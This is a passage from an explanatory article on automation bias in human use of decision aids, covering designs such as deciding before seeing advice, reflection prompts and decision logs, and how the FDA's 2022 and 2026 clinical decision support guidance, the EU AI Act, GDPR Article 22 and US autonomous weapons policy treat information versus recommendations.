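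Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow an aid without looking at evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they have seen the evidence and follow the aid anyway. Making people decide first should reduce the weak form, because they have to look at the case, but it does not stop them from deferring once they see that the aid disagrees.

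How easily an operator can settle a disagreement probably matters too. Skitka's students could do it by glancing at a gauge they knew was right. A physician who hears a faint murmur can replay the recording and still be unsure, so deferring to an AI with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent may be reasonable. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Forcing may have the same limit.

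Deciding first may still be worth the time for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. Mock jurors also blamed a radiologist less when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI. The practice could therefore make a hospital's radiologists easier to defend in court even if it did not improve their diagnoses.

### Questioning the operator's reasons

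A reflection machine asks operators about the reasons for their decisions without offering a decision of its own. If a doctor accepts an unusually large dose of chemotherapy, the machine might ask which of the patient's results support that dose, or what finding would change the doctor's mind. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines along with "defeaters", philosophers' term for information that undermines a reason for believing something. They expect both to create enough friction to make operators trust an aid critically.

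Their argument is philosophical, and the experiments closest to it had mixed results. The word "Verify" did not help Skitka's crews, but Quan and Chin's assistant, which asked users questions, helped them choose more accurately. Operators can ignore a fixed reminder more easily than a question about the case in front of them, though a question that appears in the same form 50 times a day might soon become just as easy to ignore.

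When a question is asked could matter as much as how it is worded. Tetlock's results suggest that people who have already committed to a decision will use a question to defend it. If so, a reflection machine should present its questions before the doctor enters the dose. A direct test would give two groups an aid that is sometimes wrong, then put the same questions to one group before the decision and to the other after it.

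### Giving reasons only for overrides

Some aids let an operator accept advice with one click but require a written reason for rejecting it. Even a small amount of extra work can change which option is easier for the operator. Suppose a doctor thinks that following wrong advice and overriding correct advice are equally bad, and counts either mistake as a cost of 1. Writing a reason costs k, and the probability that the advice is wrong is q. The doctor has less to lose by following the advice when:

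q < (1 − q) + k

This is the same as q < (1 + k) / 2. If writing a reason feels a tenth as bad as making a mistake (k = 0.1), the limit on q rises from 50 to 55 per cent. Any legal incentive to follow the aid would raise the limit further.

There is a case for requiring operators to justify overrides, despite the extra work. Douer and Meyer's low-ability students would have done better to copy the strong aid than to rely on their own judgment, and having to write a reason might have stopped some of their worse overrides. Overrides are also the decisions to which operators most clearly contribute, so it is natural to ask them for an explanation. But the rule does harm if the aid is often wrong or lacks information that operators have.

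In real workplaces, friction does not always make people follow an aid's advice. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts in computerised prescribing systems. Many alerts warn of risks that do not matter for the patient concerned, so overriding them is not necessarily careless. An override rate cannot show whether clinicians were careless or used good judgement unless somebody also works out how often the alerts were right.

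A technical fault gave staff at a US child welfare hotline some incorrect risk scores, so Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues could compare how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had information about the families that did not depend on the score. Schlicker's physicians mostly lacked such independent information, because they had one recording and a short description of the patient.

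Asking for reasons only after overrides also distorts the record. A reviewer can read why operators disagreed with the aid but not why they agreed, so an operator who accepts its advice without looking at the case leaves no reasoning to criticise. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would remove this difference without adding much work. Operators would have to find out that a decision was in the sample only after making it, or they could take care over the sampled cases alone.

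### What a log would have to record

A log that contains only the advice and the final decision cannot distinguish agreement from deference. Recording the operator's judgement before the advice appears solves much of this problem, as an example with a heart recording shows:

| Operator's first answer | Aid's advice | Final decision | What a reviewer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal | The operator reached the same answer without the aid |
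| Abnormal | Normal | Normal | The operator changed their answer after seeing the advice |
| Abnormal | Normal | Abnormal | The operator considered the advice and rejected it |
| Not recorded | Normal | Normal | The operator may have agreed or deferred |

The reviewer also needs to know what was on the screen at the time, including any warnings or missing data, because a later version of the software may show the case differently. The log should list the actions the operator could have chosen and the instructions in force, since a hospital rule can turn a risk score into a command.

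Recorded times are useful but easy to misread. An operator who accepted advice two seconds after it appeared can't have examined much evidence in that time. But an expert may need little time for a simple case, and a screen that stayed open for ten minutes may have had nobody in front of it. Recording how many other cases were waiting would help a reviewer tell a careless operator from an overloaded one.

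Operators may also adapt to the log. A hurried radiologist can enter any first answer just to reveal the advice. One who knows that a supervisor will see every change of mind may stick to a wrong first answer. Tetlock's experiment produced the same defensive reaction in people who had already taken a position. Supervisors could reduce this pressure by treating a well-founded change of mind as good practice. They could also review some cases before anyone knows how the patient fared, so they judge the decision on what the radiologist could have known.

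## How regulators separate information from recommendations

Designers usually decide whether an aid recommends an action, but regulators sometimes limit that choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to regulating the difference between status and command displays, because it decides which medical software to oversee based partly on what the software displays to the doctor. European law and US military policy focus more on the people and organisations that use an aid.

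### The FDA's four criteria

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. This matters because a company may need the FDA's permission to sell a device. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
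- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The first criterion settles many cases. AI that looks for bleeding in a brain scan is a device whether it describes the scan or recommends a treatment. For software that uses only a patient's records, whether it counts as a device depends mostly on the last two criteria, the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. The law expressly allows software to make recommendations, so the FDA had to decide when an output stops being a recommendation and starts to direct the doctor.

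### The 2022 guidance

In a 2019 draft, the FDA asked whether software "drives" or "informs" a doctor's decisions, a distinction similar to the one between command and status displays. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the agency dropped this test from the final version.

Under the final version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), software failed the recommendation criterion if it gave a specific output or directive about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or if it supported urgent decisions. Software that gave a list of options met the criterion, even if it ranked them.

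The FDA justified both rules by pointing to automation bias. It argued that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other information, and that in an emergency they have no time to consider it. For the first point, it cited a 2004 paper by Cummings on automation bias in urgent decisions. The FDA was therefore concerned that doctors would follow wrong advice, not that they would feel less responsible.

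The FDA's distinction differs from the one between status and command. It counted a risk score and a statement that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as specific outputs, although both are statuses. A ranked list of treatments passed the FDA's test, although a hurried doctor may treat the first entry as a command. An experiment by Rovira and colleagues also provides some evidence against the idea that lists are safer, because the harm from the more reliable aids' recommendations occurred with a full ranked list as well as with a single best choice.

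The rule could also encourage poor design. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics accused the FDA of forcing developers to offer an artificial choice where clinical guidelines supported only one treatment. Adding an option that no sensible doctor would pick does not make it easier to disagree with the software.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a specific output still fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. This approach, called enforcement discretion, does not change the law, and the FDA could revise its policy.

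The FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate, as National Law Review points out. Its examples suggest it will accept this claim generously. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, even though doctors can often choose between several reasonable drugs. A developer who rules out the alternatives also makes some of the value judgements that Zeiser thinks doctors should be able to see.

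The other main change concerns time pressure. Under the 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. In the corrected 2026 version, time pressure counts only under the review criterion, because a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also removed its warning that people are more likely to accept a single output, but it still says that urgency increases automation bias.

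Law firms disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changes. An article on JD Supra, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, argues that the FDA has expanded the ways professionals can use non-device software, partly by retreating from its concerns about automation and time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer position on single recommendations within the same overall approach. The guidance supports Covington's reading on time pressure, because software must meet all four criteria to be non-device, and software for urgent decisions that fails one of them is still a device.

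The FDA's own examples show what changed:

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff that a patient may have sepsis | Device | Device |
| Lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows the basis for them | Not a device | Not a device |
| Recommends one antibiotic | Device | No enforcement if it is the only appropriate option and the other criteria are met |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Device | No enforcement on the same conditions |
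| Predicts the risk of heart problems in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, the sepsis alert failed the recommendation criterion because it gave a specific diagnosis and supported an urgent decision. The 2026 guidance says the alert fails the recommendation criterion or the review criterion. Enforcement discretion does not help the developer, because the software would still have to meet the review criterion, and staff have too little time to examine the basis for an alarm. If the software analysed hourly heart-rate readings, it would also fail the first criterion, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern.

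The list of kidney treatments passes under both versions only if the developer tells doctors which guidelines the software uses, how the patient matches them and whether any expected data is missing. The FDA classifies a ranked list of depression treatments as a device if doctors can't read the full studies behind it or see which studies best match the patient.

The FDA regulates the sepsis alert, a status display, more strictly than a list of treatments, which is closer to a command display. This makes sense if the aim is to leave doctors the time and information to disagree. A doctor may have less opportunity to question an alert that requires an immediate response than advice they can consider overnight.

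Another pair of FDA examples shows that classification can depend on wording. In 2022, the FDA classified software as a device if it used a diagnosis and biopsy to name a specific chemotherapy drug. In 2026, it added an example of software that uses the same kind of data to identify a patient as belonging to the group for which a drug is approved. This software is not a device if it meets the review criterion. The doctor learns almost the same thing from both, but the second presents it as a status. Adam and colleagues found that people followed a flag less than a recommendation, so the wording may affect decisions, but the FDA does not require developers to check whether it does.

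### Whether doctors can disagree in practice

The review criterion is meant to ensure that professionals rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing the software's users, inputs, methods and validation in plain language. The 2026 version adds that developers should avoid overloading doctors with information. These descriptions give doctors something to check, but they are not evidence that doctors will check it or notice a mistake.

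The FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. It recommends that they describe their validation studies, but those studies measure how well the algorithm performs, not how well doctors perform when the algorithm is wrong. Le and colleagues found that people usually followed wrong predictions even when they could see the evidence behind them. A medical aid could affect doctors in a similar way and still meet the FDA's documentation recommendations.

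These rules apply to the product, not to the doctor or the hospital. A hospital that required doctors to order the first drug on a list would turn the list into a command. That alone would not make the software a device, because the criteria depend on the software's intended purpose.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, policing and decisions about public benefits. The category would probably include the aid that Zeiser's recruiter used. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interfaces.

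Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system provides "information or recommendations" for a human decision. Article 14 therefore applies to both status and command displays.

Article 6 of the EU AI Act comes closer to separating information from recommendations. A system in one of the listed areas may be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a system that ranks benefit claimants by suspected fraud would normally remain high-risk even if it made no recommendations.

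The Act regulates organisations as well as displays. Employers and public bodies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. A second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but those crews worked together, so separate checks might work better.

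None of these duties applies yet. EU lawmakers approved a delay in June 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duties on human oversight stay the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time.

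Article 14 goes further than the FDA's guidance because it requires oversight to be effective and operators to be able to override the system. But it does not set a test of whether operators catch wrong outputs. Making them aware of automation bias would be a poor substitute for such a test, since Skitka's crews still followed many wrong directives after learning about over-reliance. Providers do have to test high-risk systems and manage their risks, so technical standards or regulators could still call for trials in which operators are given wrong advice.

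### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

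This rule applies to the organisation and how it makes decisions, whatever the screen shows. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a score that the German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated for a woman who was refused a loan. A score is a status, and the lender makes the final decision. But the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender that relies heavily on a score can therefore turn a status into something closer to a command, as a hospital's rule can.

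Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so it also gives organisations an incentive to add a person who changes nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidelines that require meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities also advise organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

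Organisations must be able to show that they comply with the GDPR, so a regulator could ask for evidence that staff really review cases. But neither Article 22 nor the guidelines set a standard for that evidence. Checking whether staff notice errors in cases where the right answer is known would be more informative than measuring how often they override the aid, because a low override rate could mean either that the review is token or that the aid is accurate.

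### US policy on human judgement over force

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

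This does not mean that a person must approve every shot. In 2021, an Army colonel said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The confusion has continued. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

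The directive regulates the weapon, including its interface, and the people who use it. Interfaces must be understandable to trained operators and give them feedback on the system's status. According to a Department of Defense summary, anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. The weapon must also have performed reliably and effectively under realistic conditions.

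Realistic tests are a stronger requirement than the documentation the FDA recommends, and they could reveal whether operators reject wrong targets. But the directive sets no standard for how often operators should reject them. A weapon could perform well overall because its software is accurate, even if its operators would approve almost any target it showed them.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software such as Maven, which can suggest targets to planners, even though that software has a large effect on whom a weapon hits. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that operators and their chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This makes clear who is accountable, but not whether those people had the time and information to disagree with the software. If they did not, such a policy can create a moral crumple zone.

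In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for a curriculum to train staff in its use and limitations. It also makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but does not set a test of whether operators can recognise a wrong target. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried, and his letter to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

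Congress could extend the requirement for human judgment from weapons to planning software. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". However, the bill does not define the phrase, so a commander could argue that a few seconds' check was enough.
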